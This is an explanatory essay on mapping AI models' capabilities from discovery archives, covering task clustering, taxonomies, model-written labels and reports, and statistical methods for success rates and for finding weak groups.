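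The cycle can then repeat within each category to produce subcategories. Applied to about 7,000 failures from 83 models and 35 datasets, it produced 17 top-level categories. The most frequent are logical reasoning errors and missing required elements, while rare ones include failing to detect an existing error.

Unlike k-means groups, written categories come with descriptions that people can read, dispute and reuse. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues suggest keeping the 17 categories fixed and running only the error analysis and the assignment for a new model, so that results stay comparable over time. A fresh k-means run would change the groups themselves.

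However, the categories depend on which failures were sampled. The 7,000 failures are about 10% of those for each pair of model and dataset, so weak models and large datasets contribute more. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues suggest that the method may not be sensitive to sample size, but a single run can't establish that. They also found no overlaps among the 17 categories, though the descriptions do seem to overlap in places. For example, "Specification Misinterpretation" includes incorrectly formatted parameters, but the separate categories for formatting errors and tool use could include some of the same cases.

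The same cycle could sort the skill phrases of a whole discovery archive, including those for tasks the subject solved. It would need an option for phrases that fit no category, because otherwise the model has to assign every task to a category, as k-means does.

### Trees that mix several methods

Different groups may need different rules. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a system for sorting the steps of AI agents, language models that carry out long jobs by calling tools and reacting to the results. In its simplest version, the system runs a single round of k-means on the embeddings, and a model names each group from a small sample. In the more elaborate version, a coding agent builds the tree. The agent searches the records, looks for terms typical of a group, and proposes splits with k-means. It then examines the results, merging groups that are nearly the same and splitting mixed ones.

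At each branch, the agent can choose how steps get into a group. An embedding rule sends a step to the nearest centre. A text pattern (a regular expression, or regex) catches steps that contain certain wording. A definition leaves the decision to a model that reads the description of each group. For this last option, Taxi can use what Dar calls a "Jev-style" decision model, which returns a choice with probabilities and writes no text. Dar compares the options, with an ordinary generative model for reference:

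| Rule | Cost per step | After a change to the tree | Coverage | What defines a group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Low, paid once | Cheap | Full | Closeness |
| Text pattern | None | Cheap | Partial | Wording |
| Decision model | Medium | Run the model again | Full | A definition |
| Generative model | High | Run the model again | Full | A definition |

Full coverage means that the rule can give an answer for every step, though some answers may be wrong. The decision model has an explicit "none of these" option and a confidence threshold, and Taxi leaves a step unassigned if no rule matches it. Dar still treats the decision models as experimental because nobody has tested them end to end. According to Dar, the agent-built trees improve precision substantially. However, they can miss nuances and become a poor fit as the agents' behaviour changes.

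Taxi is built for millions of steps, and having a generative model read them all would be too expensive. A discovery archive of 1,330 tasks is small enough that cost is no reason to avoid definitions. Text patterns are useful at any size. In the GPT-4o run, a task that needs a judge model calls a function with a fixed name. Searching the programs for that name would separate these tasks from the ones that code can score, a division that an embedding could only approximate.

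### Categories from data and categories from theory

All the procedures so far derive their categories from the data, and so they can only describe what the data contains. Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026), in *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*, start from research on human cognition instead. Their taxonomy has 91 subskills in 14 domains, arranged in three layers:

| Layer | Domains |
|---|---|
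| Primitive | Perception, attention, memory |
| Constructed | Language (meaning), language (use in context), reasoning, emotion, theory of mind |
| Integrative | Metacognition, social reasoning and interaction, planning and decision-making, creativity and innovation, cultural competence, moral reasoning |

To build it, they took recurring concepts from textbooks and handbooks, and ten research assistants searched the past 50 years of literature to refine the definitions. They then merged or dropped concepts that did not suit language models, such as fine motor control. They assigned domains to layers by asking which abilities develop earlier in people and which support other abilities, giving the second question more weight when the two disagreed. Finally, they rewrote the definitions in terms of observable behaviour.

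A taxonomy of this kind can show which domains research has neglected. Fang and colleagues used it to sort 15,934 papers about language models from four conferences. Reasoning and meaning in language each received direct attention in more than a fifth of the papers, while six of the 14 domains appeared in fewer than 2%. Grouping the papers by similarity would have produced many groups about reasoning, but no empty group to show that a domain was neglected.

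The GPT-4o map also has no row whose name mentions memory or attention, though it has separate rows for stories, poetry, humour and metaphors. GPT-4o may have rarely invented memory or attention tasks, or they may be spread across other rows. Sorting the archive into the 14 domains would help to tell which.

Categories drawn from theory may not match the way models fail. Fang and colleagues caution that language models need not share the structure of human cognition, and that building the taxonomy does not validate the dependencies it proposes. The categories can also be hard to apply. The arithmetic task needs both reasoning and memory for the running value, so the failure could belong under either domain.

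Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026) argue the opposite in *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*. Their system, AdaMAST, derives categories of failure from the records of a particular agent system. Across six domains, the resulting taxonomies had an average Jaccard overlap of only 0.14, which for two taxonomies of 20 categories each would mean about five in common. Cemri and colleagues conclude that no fixed list could have anticipated the rest. That seems right for narrow failures, such as choosing a greedy strategy for a programming problem that needs a different technique. But two taxonomies built separately from the same domain would probably not overlap perfectly either, so 0.14 should be compared with the overlap between such pairs. An older fixed list of 14 failure modes also did as well as AdaMAST in some of their tests.

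As a compromise, AdaMAST fixes three broad headings in advance and derives the categories under them from the data. The headings are based on what a developer would have to repair: the system around the agents, the role of one agent, or knowledge of the subject.

The system also checks the categories before anyone can use them. Four language models independently label the same five records, none of which were used to build the taxonomy. Cemri and colleagues measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. The taxonomy passes if the average kappa between pairs of models reaches 0.75 and the categories cover enough of the failures. Otherwise, the system merges, adds or renames categories and tries again, for up to five rounds.

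Cemri and colleagues note that passing only shows that different annotators can apply the categories consistently. Four models could agree on a bad category, so the researchers also compared the labels with those of human experts on an existing dataset. AdaMAST's categories reached a kappa of 0.68, and the dataset's own handwritten categories reached 0.52.

For a discovery archive, it makes sense to find the groups in the data first and then tag each task with domains from a theory. The groups reflect the tasks the scientist invented, and the tags show which domains it left out.

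### How many groups, how deep, and one group or several

The number of groups should depend mainly on who will use the map and how many tasks there are. With 25 groups, the 1,330 tasks average 53 per group, and one more failure changes a typical group's success rate by about two percentage points. With 100 groups, the average would be 13, and one more failure would change the rate by almost eight points. A silhouette score can help choose between 20 and 25 groups, but it doesn't account for readers' needs or the reliability of a success rate. A separate check is needed to show whether the groups would recur in a second run.

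Depth lets a map serve more than one reader. A decision-maker can read the top level and a developer can go further down. Left to themselves, however, automatic methods often choose an unhelpful depth. *TaBIIC2* (2026) compares several methods on records of cars:

| Method | Categories | Levels | Categories with several parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical clustering | 19,858 | 21 | 0 |
| Formal concept analysis | 9,677 | 8 | 9,652 |
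| ChatGPT 5.2 | 66 | 4 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 4 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7 | 3 | 0 |

Hierarchical clustering repeatedly joins the two closest groups, so it produced a tree with a separate end point for almost every car. The language models produced readable trees, but Claude Opus 4.6 divided some 88,000 cars into only four groups at the lowest level. Car records are much more regular than tasks, so the exact numbers won't carry over, but the contrast between the two methods probably will. That contrast is a reason to limit the number of levels and the size of groups before starting.

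The shape of the tree can also reveal mistakes. *TaxoAdapt* (2025) found two common faults in taxonomies of research papers built by other methods. Some categories had only one subcategory, which adds a level without dividing anything. Other categories sat beside broader or narrower ones at the same level, such as sentiment analysis beside emotion detection. A person can find both faults in a few minutes by reading the tree from the top.

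More levels don't necessarily make categories more useful. When Cemri and colleagues compared AdaMAST's three-part taxonomy with a flat list, the full version did 3.3 percentage points better on one benchmark and 1.7 on another, but neither difference was statistically conclusive. For an archive of about 1,330 tasks, two levels are probably enough. Ten to twenty categories would fit on a page, with groups of at least 20 tasks below them.

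The last choice is whether a task may belong to several groups. HDBSCAN and k-means allow only one, although HDBSCAN also reports how strongly each task belongs to its group, which can help find borderline cases. Formal concept analysis, which defines categories by shared attributes, put nearly all its categories under several parents. The 14 cognitive domains overlap by design, and about 12% of the papers that Fang and colleagues sorted dealt directly with both reasoning and meaning in language.

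Allowing a record to belong to several categories preserves more information. With one category per record, a list of 20 categories could distinguish only 20 kinds of failure. AdaMAST can attach several categories to one record, and 89% of the resulting combinations were unique, even though the descriptions were about 18 times shorter than the original material on failures.

Counting a task in several groups also makes success rates harder to interpret. If an arithmetic task counts under arithmetic, multi-step instructions and puzzles, one failure lowers three rates, and low rates in all three rows may reflect the same few tasks. The rows also no longer add up to the size of the archive, so a reader can't easily tell whether any tasks are missing. A sensible arrangement is to give each task one group in the main table and keep its other facets as tags, so that it counts only once.

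## Naming the groups and writing the report

Grouping produces only lists of tasks, so each group still needs a name and an explanation of what it shows. In the GPT-4o run, the model itself wrote both through separate requests, or calls. Each group needs one call to write its label, one to choose examples and one to analyse it. A final call writes the overview, so 25 groups need 76 calls. Later calls work largely from the output of earlier ones, so an early mistake can reach the first page of the report.

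### The labelling prompt

For each group, Lu and colleagues give GPT-4o the name, description and stated capability of every task. They ask it to reason about what the tasks have in common, then return a label of at most ten words and the overall capability the tasks measure. They ask for specific keywords, such as "poem" or "logic puzzles", and forbid general terms, such as "problem-solving".

GPT-4o did not always comply. The label of the weakest row in the map, "Advanced mathematical reasoning and multi-step problem-solving", contains the forbidden term.

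A more serious difficulty is that GPT-4o labels each group without seeing the others. It called the largest group, with 185 tasks, "Creative generation, logic puzzles, and computational reasoning", and the next largest, with 104 tasks, "Puzzle-solving and creation involving logic, language, and geometry". Someone who wants to know how well GPT-4o solves logic puzzles could look at either group, but the success rate is 89.7% in one and 70.2% in the other.

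The labelling call also leaves out the subject's results, which is sensible because a label should describe the tasks, not how well the subject did. It leaves out the tasks' actual instructions too, which is riskier because the descriptions are only the scientist's account of what each task involves.

### What the labelling model should see

A label can be too broad to be useful, too narrow to cover its group, or equally true of other groups. The material given to the labelling model affects which of these errors is most likely.

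| Material | Error it guards against | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| All members of the group | Too narrow | Too broad, or true of other groups |
| A random sample | A label based on a few hand-picked members | Too narrow, if the sample misses a small theme |
| A sample plus similar items from outside the group | True of other groups, and often too broad | Emphasis on a minor difference |
| Descriptions of the subgroups | Too narrow, because every subgroup must be covered | Too broad, especially near the top of a tree |

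Clio, the system for studying conversations, names each group using contrasting examples. Tamkin and colleagues give the labelling model 50 random summaries from the group and the 50 summaries from other groups that are closest to the group's centre. The model writes a two-sentence description and then a name of at most ten words, which must fit most of the group's summaries and distinguish it from its neighbours. They instruct the model to write specific names, such as "Assist with high school math homework" rather than "Help with homework".

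Most groups in the GPT-4o map have fewer than 50 tasks, so a sample of 50 would include all their members. Adding contrasting items for these groups would take little extra effort and wouldn't displace any members. It would also have shown GPT-4o that two neighbouring groups both contained logic puzzles. If the model still couldn't find a difference between them, the map-maker would have reason to suspect the grouping, because relabelling a mixed group doesn't make it coherent.

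EvalTree labels its tree from the bottom up. Each question already has a skill phrase, and GPT-4o mini describes each node above by summarising its children's descriptions. Zeng and colleagues instruct it to cover every child's description "without going beyond them" and not simply to list them. Above the lowest level, the model receives only descriptions, so any error in them passes upwards. The prompt also omits the sizes of the subgroups, so a subgroup of five questions can influence the wording as much as one of 500.

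One of their examples shows how misleading the result can be. They built a tree for Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. In the node labeled "Facilitating inclusive, ethical, and strategic communication and engagement across diverse and sensitive contexts", two small models, Zephyr-7B-β and Alpaca 13B, ranked well above GPT-4.

Zeng and colleagues found many toxic requests among the node's questions, and voters had tended to prefer models that complied over models that refused. Before anyone read these records, the label made the node sound like a test of tact, and its ranking looked like a weakness in GPT-4.

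Clio names parent groups twice, which helps the names match their contents. A model first proposes parent names and assigns the lower groups to them, then renames each parent based on the groups assigned to it. A map-maker should also rename groups after merging or splitting them by hand, because the old names may no longer fit.

### Evidence from scientific papers

The best evidence on how much material a labelling model needs comes from research that maps scientific literature. In *How Much Structure Do LLMs Need?*, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) reconstructed the collections of papers behind 100 published literature maps. They had models describe the groups under different conditions, then assigned each paper to the most similar description. They compared these assignments with the original groups using the adjusted Rand index, where 0 means agreement at chance level and 1 means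 a perfect match. The table gives the medians for two ways of grouping papers.

| Material given to the model | Groups based on shared references | Groups based on direct citations |
|---|---|---|
| Search query only | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| All papers, without groups | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| All papers, already grouped | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Ten most central papers in each group | 0.16 | 0.33 |

The models did much better when an algorithm had already formed the groups. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez conclude that models are better at interpreting groups than at forming them. Giving the models every paper helped with groups based on shared references, which tend to be broad. Ten central papers were enough for citation groups, which often form around a few influential works.

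The groups in a discovery archive probably resemble the broad kind, because their tasks are grouped by general similarity rather than around an influential task. They are also small enough that there is little reason to show the model only some of the descriptions.

Even the best scores are low, so a reader could not reliably reconstruct the groups from their descriptions. Descriptions written by human experts scored only 0.05 on the shared-reference groups. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez caution that the experts were writing to explain a field to scholars, not to reproduce a particular grouping, so their low score doesn't show that the models are better experts.

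Murray, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Using language models to label clusters of scientific documents*, deal with labels that fit their own group but also fit others. After a model has labelled every group, software makes three checks:

1. The label must have between 3 and 50 characters, because a longer one usually means that the model added an explanation.
2. No two groups may have the same label. If they do, the model must rewrite both.
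3. The label's embedding must be closer to a summary of its own group than to a summary of any other.

The model then retries each failed label, with the rejected wording listed as something to avoid. The software repeats this until all labels pass, for up to ten rounds.

The third check is the most useful for a capability map. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 was the scientist, the map included the groups "Biomimetic Design and Sustainable Engineering Solutions" and "Biomimetic AI for Environmental and Sustainability Solutions". A check for duplicates would miss them because the labels differ, but a reader would struggle to tell which group a new task belonged to. Comparing each label with both groups might expose the overlap.

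Murray and colleagues also found that labels became less specific when the model received fewer keywords, although twelve keywords per group gave much the same labels as sixteen. They distinguish a descriptive label, such as "Particle physics", from a characteristic one, which lists a group's most distinctive terms, such as "standard model, higgs, lhc". The descriptive label is easier to read, but the list is more specific and comes directly from the documents. A capability map could print a few of these terms beneath each label with almost no extra work.

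Another approach is to ask for several candidate labels. In *Trustworthy Domain-Specific AI for Structured Knowledge Retrieval and Reasoning* (2026), a model proposes phrases from a group's main terms, and software ranks them by how close their embeddings are to the group's average. This should filter out odd suggestions. However, the phrase closest to one group could be just as close to a neighbouring group, so the method still needs a comparison between groups.

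### From labels to a report

After labelling, Lu and colleagues use three more kinds of call. The table shows what GPT-4o receives in each.

| Call | Receives | Does not receive | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose examples | The group's label, capability, size and success rate; tasks with answers and results | Other groups | Up to three surprising successes and three surprising failures |
| Analyse the group | The label and capability; all task names; success rates overall and by difficulty; the chosen examples | Answers to the tasks not chosen; other groups | An analysis, a comment on each example, and insights |
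| Write the overview | Summaries of all groups and overall statistics | The full task records | An abstract, a summary, and lists of insights, surprises and failures |

The analyses can quote at most six examples per group, or no more than 150 of the 1,330 tasks. The other 1,180 or more contribute only a name and a share of the statistics. The calls that analyse individual groups have some of the answers, but only the call that writes the overview can compare groups, and it can't check its claims against the answers.

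The prompts also affect the tone. Every stage after labelling asks for surprises, and the analysis prompt asks how the findings connect to "broader questions about LLM capabilities", which encourages GPT-4o to generalise from a few examples. When choosing examples, GPT-4o is allowed to return an empty list if nothing is surprising, but the overview prompt asks for long, detailed lists of surprising capabilities and failures, which makes it harder for GPT-4o to conclude that a run found little of interest.

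One safeguard is a note in the analysis prompt telling GPT-4o to check which capabilities the examples really test. This is good advice because the stated capability comes from the labelling call, which did not include the instructions. It would also help to require a task's identifier after each claim, since the overview prompt asks only for references to groups, and a group can contain 185 tasks.

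### The origami tasks, from record to overview

For example, the group for procedural instructions has 34 tasks, of which the scientist rated 14 as moderate and 20 as hard. GPT-4o labeled the group "Step-by-step procedural generation and troubleshooting instructions" and named its capability "Procedural understanding, technical communication, and instructional clarity".

The first two examples in the report are about origami. In one, GPT-4o had to describe a square sheet after it was folded and unfolded along both diagonals, then across the middle in both directions. It correctly answered that the creases form an asterisk and divide the square into eight triangles. According to the scientist's description, the task also involves generating new origami instructions, but the printed instruction requires only an interpretation.

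In the other example, GPT-4o had to write instructions for folding a paper crane. Its answer begins with the same four creases as in the first task. The two examples therefore overlap, and neither is strong evidence of spatial reasoning. A model could have learned the crease pattern from the many published instructions for the crane. A better test would use an unfamiliar sequence of folds, with some left closed so that later creases pass through several layers.

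In its comment on the first example, GPT-4o calls the success surprising because the task requires spatial reasoning, and infers "a robust capacity for understanding and visualizing procedural instructions". The group analysis then cites high success rates on origami tasks as evidence of strong procedural and spatial skills, and suggests uses in technical writing. The analysis omits troubleshooting, which is part of the group's label.

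In the overview, the finding becomes "a surprising proficiency in spatial reasoning and procedural communication", with possible uses in education and technical writing. This is now a general claim about spatial reasoning, although spatial tasks have one of the lower success rates in the map.

The group's success rate is 97.1% in the published table but 92.94% in the report. The table counts tasks, and 33 of the 34 passed. The report seems to count individual attempts. With two problems per task and five attempts at each problem, there are 340 attempts, and 316 successes would give 92.94%. Both figures are reasonable, but each should be labeled with its unit.

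The order of the groups may also have affected the overview. Its three surprising capabilities come from the first, second and fourth groups in the report. Three groups picked at random from the 25 would all be among the first four only about once in 575 tries. But this pattern was noticed afterwards, and the surprising failures come from later groups, so order can't be the whole explanation. Still, it would take little compute to run the overview call several times with the groups shuffled and keep only the findings that recur. Tamkin and colleagues shuffle the list of parent categories when a model assigns groups to them, to avoid this kind of bias.

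### Choosing the examples

Readers tend to remember examples better than percentages, so the choice of examples matters a lot. Lu and colleagues tried two ways of finding surprising tasks at scale before choosing by hand.

First, Lu and colleagues asked crowd workers who had used language models whether each success or failure surprised them. The workers marked about 37% of tasks as surprising. At that rate, the whole archive would yield about 490 surprising tasks, far too many for a report. Lu and colleagues take the 37% rate as a sign that even experienced users did not share a clear idea of what the models should be able to do.

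They also asked the model to predict which tasks people would find surprising. Its choices often differed from theirs. It sometimes picked trivial successes and missed failures they found striking. In the end, they chose the paper's examples themselves and searched the web for each one to check that GPT-4o had not memorised it from a popular source. They acknowledge that this was subjective and took more work.

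The failures with the arithmetic sequence and the word "dog" came from this manual selection. GPT-4o still chooses the examples in the automatic report, so they are probably less revealing. Lu and colleagues recommend some manual review of the report and list better selection as future work.

A map-maker could avoid part of the difficulty by replacing "surprising" with rules that software can apply. For instance, the software could list failures on tasks that the scientist rated very easy and successes on tasks it rated very difficult. These ratings are only estimates, but anyone could repeat the selection and dispute the rule.

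Each group also needs a typical example, since surprising examples alone give a poor idea of what the group contains. The labelling system in *Trustworthy Domain-Specific AI* stores the document closest to each group's average for display, and the same rule would work for tasks. Adding one or two tasks drawn at random would also help, because neither the model nor the map-maker could have chosen them to support a particular interpretation.

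### Interactive maps

An interactive map lets readers choose the examples themselves. Zeng and colleagues published an interface in which a user can open any node of an EvalTree to see its subgroups, its questions and the model's performance on them. A developer could start with a low success rate in mathematics, follow the weakest branch down, and read the failed questions there.

Clio offers a tree and a two-dimensional map that shows finer groups as the user zooms in. Selecting a group shows how it breaks down by other attributes, such as language or number of turns, and how these have changed over time. For a discovery archive, colouring the map by scoring method would quickly show whether most groups with perfect success rates were scored by a judge model.

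Tamkin and colleagues describe a "traces" feature, which opens representative examples from a group. For private conversations, they limit it to employees with an authorised need. The tasks in a discovery archive are synthetic, so its map can usually let every reader open the records.

Clio has since become "Anthropic Insights", according to *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026). In August 2026, Anthropic presented a pilot that lets outside researchers run studies with the system, and published group summaries from it.

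Interactive maps also have weaknesses. Model-written labels still guide the reader's search, and distances on a flat map can mislead. Two people may explore the same map and reach different findings, which no one can check unless the explorers record the paths they took. A decision-maker with ten minutes will probably not explore the map at all. The most practical arrangement seems to be a short written report with each entry linked to its place in an interactive map.

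### What a good entry contains

*Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026), a study of how language models represent concepts internally, treats labels written by a model as "hypotheses for inspection". The researchers keep the prompts, the evidence given to the model, its raw output and the cleaned labels. They don't let the labels influence the grouping, and they state which later summaries depend on the labels. A capability map should follow the same practice so that anyone who doubts a label can see how it was produced.

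The next table shows what an entry should contain, using the procedural group as an example. The label and inclusion rule are suggestions, and someone would have to check them against all 34 tasks.

| Field | Purpose | Procedural group |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Names the kind of task without judging the subject | Writing, interpreting and troubleshooting step-by-step instructions |
| Inclusion rule | Lets another person decide whether a new task belongs | The subject must write, interpret or correct an ordered practical procedure; recipes have their own group |
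| Count | Shows how much evidence there is | 34 tasks with two problems each |
| Success rate and uncertainty | Gives the result, its unit and a plausible range | 33 of 34 tasks passed, or 97.1% (95% interval: about 85% to 99%) |
| Typical example | Shows what most of the group is like | The task closest to the group's average embedding |
| Atypical examples | Show the limits of the label and the success rate | The one failed task, and the task furthest from the average |
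| Records | Let a reader check the entry | Links to all 34 programs, answers and scores |
| Origin of the label | Shows who or what wrote it, and from what material | GPT-4o's original label and prompt, with any later edits |

The inclusion rule takes the most work, because the map-maker has to read the borderline cases. It should cover what the group excludes as well as what it includes, especially when a neighbouring group has similar tasks. The rule makes the entry easier to test, since two people can apply it separately and see whether they agree. A developer who wants to retest the group can also use it to write new tasks, whereas with only a ten-word label they would largely have to guess what belongs.

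## Computing success rates and finding weak groups

A group's success rate is its number of passes divided by its number of tasks. The rate depends on what counts as a pass, and a low rate can reflect a real weakness, chance, faulty scoring or the way the tasks were grouped.

### Counting tasks or attempts

The procedural group has two success rates, probably because Lu and colleagues' table counts tasks, while GPT-4o's report counts attempts, ten per task. The same explanation fits advanced mathematics and the archive as a whole.

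| Group | Published table | GPT-4o's report | Attempts that fit the report's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural instructions | 97.1% (33 of 34 tasks) | 92.94% | 316 of 340 |
| Advanced mathematics | 54.8% (17 of 31 tasks) | 56.13% | 174 of 310 |
| Whole archive | 89.2% (1,187 of 1,330 tasks) | 87.57% | 11,647 of 13,300 |

I inferred this explanation from the numbers, but the report's success rates by difficulty support it. The rates are 95.00% for the 14 moderate procedural tasks (133 of 140 attempts) and 91.50% for the 20 hard ones (183 of 200), which add up to exactly 316 successes. The scientific reasoning group's 97.75% doesn't correspond to a whole number of successes. It would mean 674.5 in 690 attempts, perhaps because one scoring program gave half credit against its instructions.

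The 60% pass mark also exaggerates differences. The next table shows the chance of at least six successes in ten attempts, assuming the software pools the two problems and the attempts are independent.

| Chance of success on each attempt | Chance of passing the task |
|---|---|
| 90% | 99.8% |
| 80% | 96.7% |
| 70% | 85.0% |
| 60% | 63.3% |
| 50% | 37.7% |
| 40% | 16.6% |

A model that gets a task wrong one time in five will therefore almost always pass it. In the procedural group, GPT-4o failed 24 attempts. The one failed task can account for at most ten of them, so at least 14 came from tasks the table records as passes. The rate per attempt is more useful to someone who needs a model to work every time, while the rate per task is closer to what the model can usually do.

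### How uncertain a rate is

A rate from 31 tasks would probably have been different with another 31 tasks of the same kind. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for the underlying rate, using a method that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. The Wilson interval is a good choice for small groups:

interval = [ p + z²/2n ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of tasks and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For advanced mathematics, p is 0.548 and n is 31. The formula gives 0.543 ± 0.165, or about 38% to 71%.

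Many evaluations use a simpler formula, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), which relies on the central limit theorem and works well only for large samples.

| Group | Passed | Simple formula | Wilson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced mathematics | 17 of 31 | 37% to 72% | 38% to 71% |
| Procedural instructions | 33 of 34 | 91% to 103% | 85% to 99% |
| Metaphors and analogies | 34 of 34 | 100% to 100% | 90% to 100% |

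The simple formula causes little error for success rates in the middle of the range. Near the top, where most of GPT-4o's groups are, it gives intervals that extend above 100% or have zero width. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested it on simulated results with known true rates. Even with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and less often with smaller samples. They recommend Wilson intervals or a Bayesian method that starts by treating all rates as equally likely. For 34 passes out of 34, the Bayesian method also gives about 90% to 100%.

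Results from repeated attempts at one task are correlated, because a model that makes a mistake on a task once will often repeat it. A Wilson interval based on all 310 attempts in the mathematics group, which runs from 51% to 62%, is therefore too narrow. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated related questions, only a Bayesian model that accounted for the relation gave reliable intervals at every sample size. Counting each task once is simpler and avoids most of this problem.

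Neither method accounts for mistakes by the judge model or for the novelty filter, which makes the archive an unusual sample of tasks. So the true uncertainty is wider than any of these intervals.

### The lowest of 25 groups

A map with many groups will have a low one even if the subject is equally good at everything. Suppose there are 25 groups of 30 tasks and the true success rate is 88% in all of them, which is close to GPT-4o's overall rate. The standard error of one group's rate is

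√(0.88 × 0.12 / 30) = 0.059, or 5.9 percentage points.

The lowest of 25 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.97 standard deviations below the mean. The worst group should therefore score about

88% − 1.97 × 5.9 = 76%.

An exact calculation with whole numbers of tasks gives 75%. In 43% of such maps, at least one group would score 73% or less. A reader who saw only that group would probably call it a weakness.

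We can test the real groups in the same way. For each group, the table gives the p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as low as the observed one if GPT-4o's true success rate in that group were 88%.

| Group | Passed | Rate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | 73 of 104 | 70.2% | About 1 in a million |
| Advanced mathematics | 17 of 31 | 54.8% | About 5 in a million |
| Spatial manipulation | 38 of 51 | 74.5% | 0.6% |
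| Data interpretation | 38 of 49 | 77.6% | 2.8% |
| Game design | 18 of 22 | 81.8% | 27% |

The first four groups would count as weak at the usual limit of 5%, but 25 tests at that limit can easily produce a false alarm. The Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5% by dividing the limit by the number of tests. This lowers the limit to 0.2%, and only puzzles and mathematics still count as weak.

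The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It is designed to limit the false discovery rate, the average share of reported findings that are false. For a target of 10%, the map-maker sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 10%/25, the second with twice that, and so on. Spatial manipulation is third and meets its limit of 1.2%, but data interpretation is fourth and does not meet its limit of 1.6%.

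GPT-4o's report used no such test. Its overview lists game design, advanced mathematics and mathematical proofs as surprising failures. The success rate in game design is unremarkable for a group of 22 tasks, and GPT-4o passed 19 of the 21 proof tasks, which is slightly above its average. The list omits the puzzle group, which had 31 failures. Individual failures in game design or proofs may still be interesting, but they don't show that GPT-4o is weak in those areas.

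The problem is common when language models look for patterns. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, tested existing methods in which a model searches for regular behaviours in another model. Between 40% and 95% of the reported patterns were false. They then used half the budget to find patterns and half to test them with new queries, and applied a procedure called eBH. This brought the false discovery rate close to their 10% target, but also produced 36% fewer true discoveries on average.

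eBH replaces each p-value with an e-value, which is larger when the evidence against chance is stronger. One conversion is E = 0.5/√p. The procedure sorts the e-values from largest to smallest and finds the last position k at which

k × E ≥ (number of tests) ÷ (target rate).

For the GPT-4o map, the right-hand side is 25/0.10 = 250. Puzzles have an e-value of about 495 and mathematics about 234, so their products are 495 and 468, and both groups pass. Spatial manipulation has an e-value of 6.4, so its product is 19 and it fails. eBH is stricter here than Benjamini–Hochberg, but its guarantee holds for any dependence between the tests. This makes it useful for trees, where a parent group and its subgroups share tasks.

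Even a real weakness tends to look worse than it is if the map-maker picked it for its low score. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) show this in *Measurement Under Selection* with 160 questions that Claude Haiku 4.5 answered from linked tables. In the half they used to find weaknesses, the error rate was 67 percentage points higher for questions that needed a long chain of lookups than for the others. In the other half, the gap was 48 points. Across the six patterns they confirmed, the three largest gaps from the first half shrank in the second, while the three smallest grew.

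Strict tests also miss real weaknesses. If a group of 30 tasks has a true success rate of 75%, the Bonferroni test against 88% would detect the weakness only about one time in five, and an uncorrected test only about half the time. In simulations with the sample sizes of Repantis and colleagues, their procedure confirmed a true difference of 15 points less than 10% of the time. Standard corrections can also be stricter than intended on small samples. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports simulated comparisons with 30 yes-or-no scores per option, in which Bonferroni produced a false alarm in only 1% of cases, well below the conventional 5%. A group that has no significant result may therefore just be too small, so the map should not list it as a strength.

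### Testing groups on the data that formed them

All these tests are valid only if the grouping method did not use the outcomes. If someone sorts people into a tall group and a short group, a test will show that the groups differ in height, but the sorting guaranteed that result.

*Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering* (Gao, Bien and Witten, 2020) demonstrates the problem with 100 points drawn from a single cloud, so no real groups existed. An algorithm divided the points into three clusters, and the ordinary test checked whether two of the clusters had different averages. Over 2,000 repetitions, the test found differences far too often. *Selective inference for k-means clustering* (Chen and Witten, 2022) reports the same excess of false positives for k-means, and *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (Chen and Gao, 2023) reports it for tests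 of one feature at a time.

Gao and colleagues found that splitting the data does not remove the false positives. They formed clusters from one set of points, assigned a second set to the nearest clusters and tested only the second set. The false positives remained because assigning the new points also used their values. Their own test calculates how often chance would produce such a large difference in data that led to the same clusters, rather than in any data.

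The GPT-4o map could have this problem because the embedded text includes a line on whether GPT-4o succeeded. Holding back half the archive would not help if the software then assigned those tasks to groups using the same line. The corrected tests assume normally distributed measurements and would need to be adapted for pass/fail results. The tests above are reasonable if the map-maker leaves outcomes out of the grouping, because the outcomes are then new information. The p-values for puzzles and mathematics are so small that the outcome line probably can't explain them, but the result for spatial manipulation is less certain.

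### How EvalTree extracts weaknesses

On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, GPT-4o mini scored 75.1% on calculating combinations and arrangements but 49.1% on analysing geometric relationships with trigonometry. Chance alone would produce a gap of 26 points about 8% of the time with 20 questions on each skill, but almost never with 100.

EvalTree searches a whole tree of skills for such cases. The user sets a threshold for acceptable accuracy, and the algorithm then makes two passes:

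1. At every node, run a binomial test of whether the accuracy is significantly below the threshold, with a 5% limit. This is the same kind of test as in the table of GPT-4o's groups.
2. Start again at the top of the tree. Extract a node as a weakness if it has at least five questions, it fails to reach the threshold by this test, and so does every direct child with at least 20 questions.
3. After extracting a node, skip everything below it. Otherwise, go on to its children. A branch ends when its nodes have fewer than five questions.

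The condition on children keeps the description specific. Suppose the threshold is 88% and a mathematics node has 60 questions, of which the subject solves 42. The node has two children: one with 30 questions on percentages, of which the subject solves 27, and one with 30 on sequences of operations, of which it solves 15. The parent is significantly below 88%, but the percentages child is not, so the algorithm moves down and extracts only the sequences child. Because it skips everything below an extracted node, no question counts towards two weaknesses.

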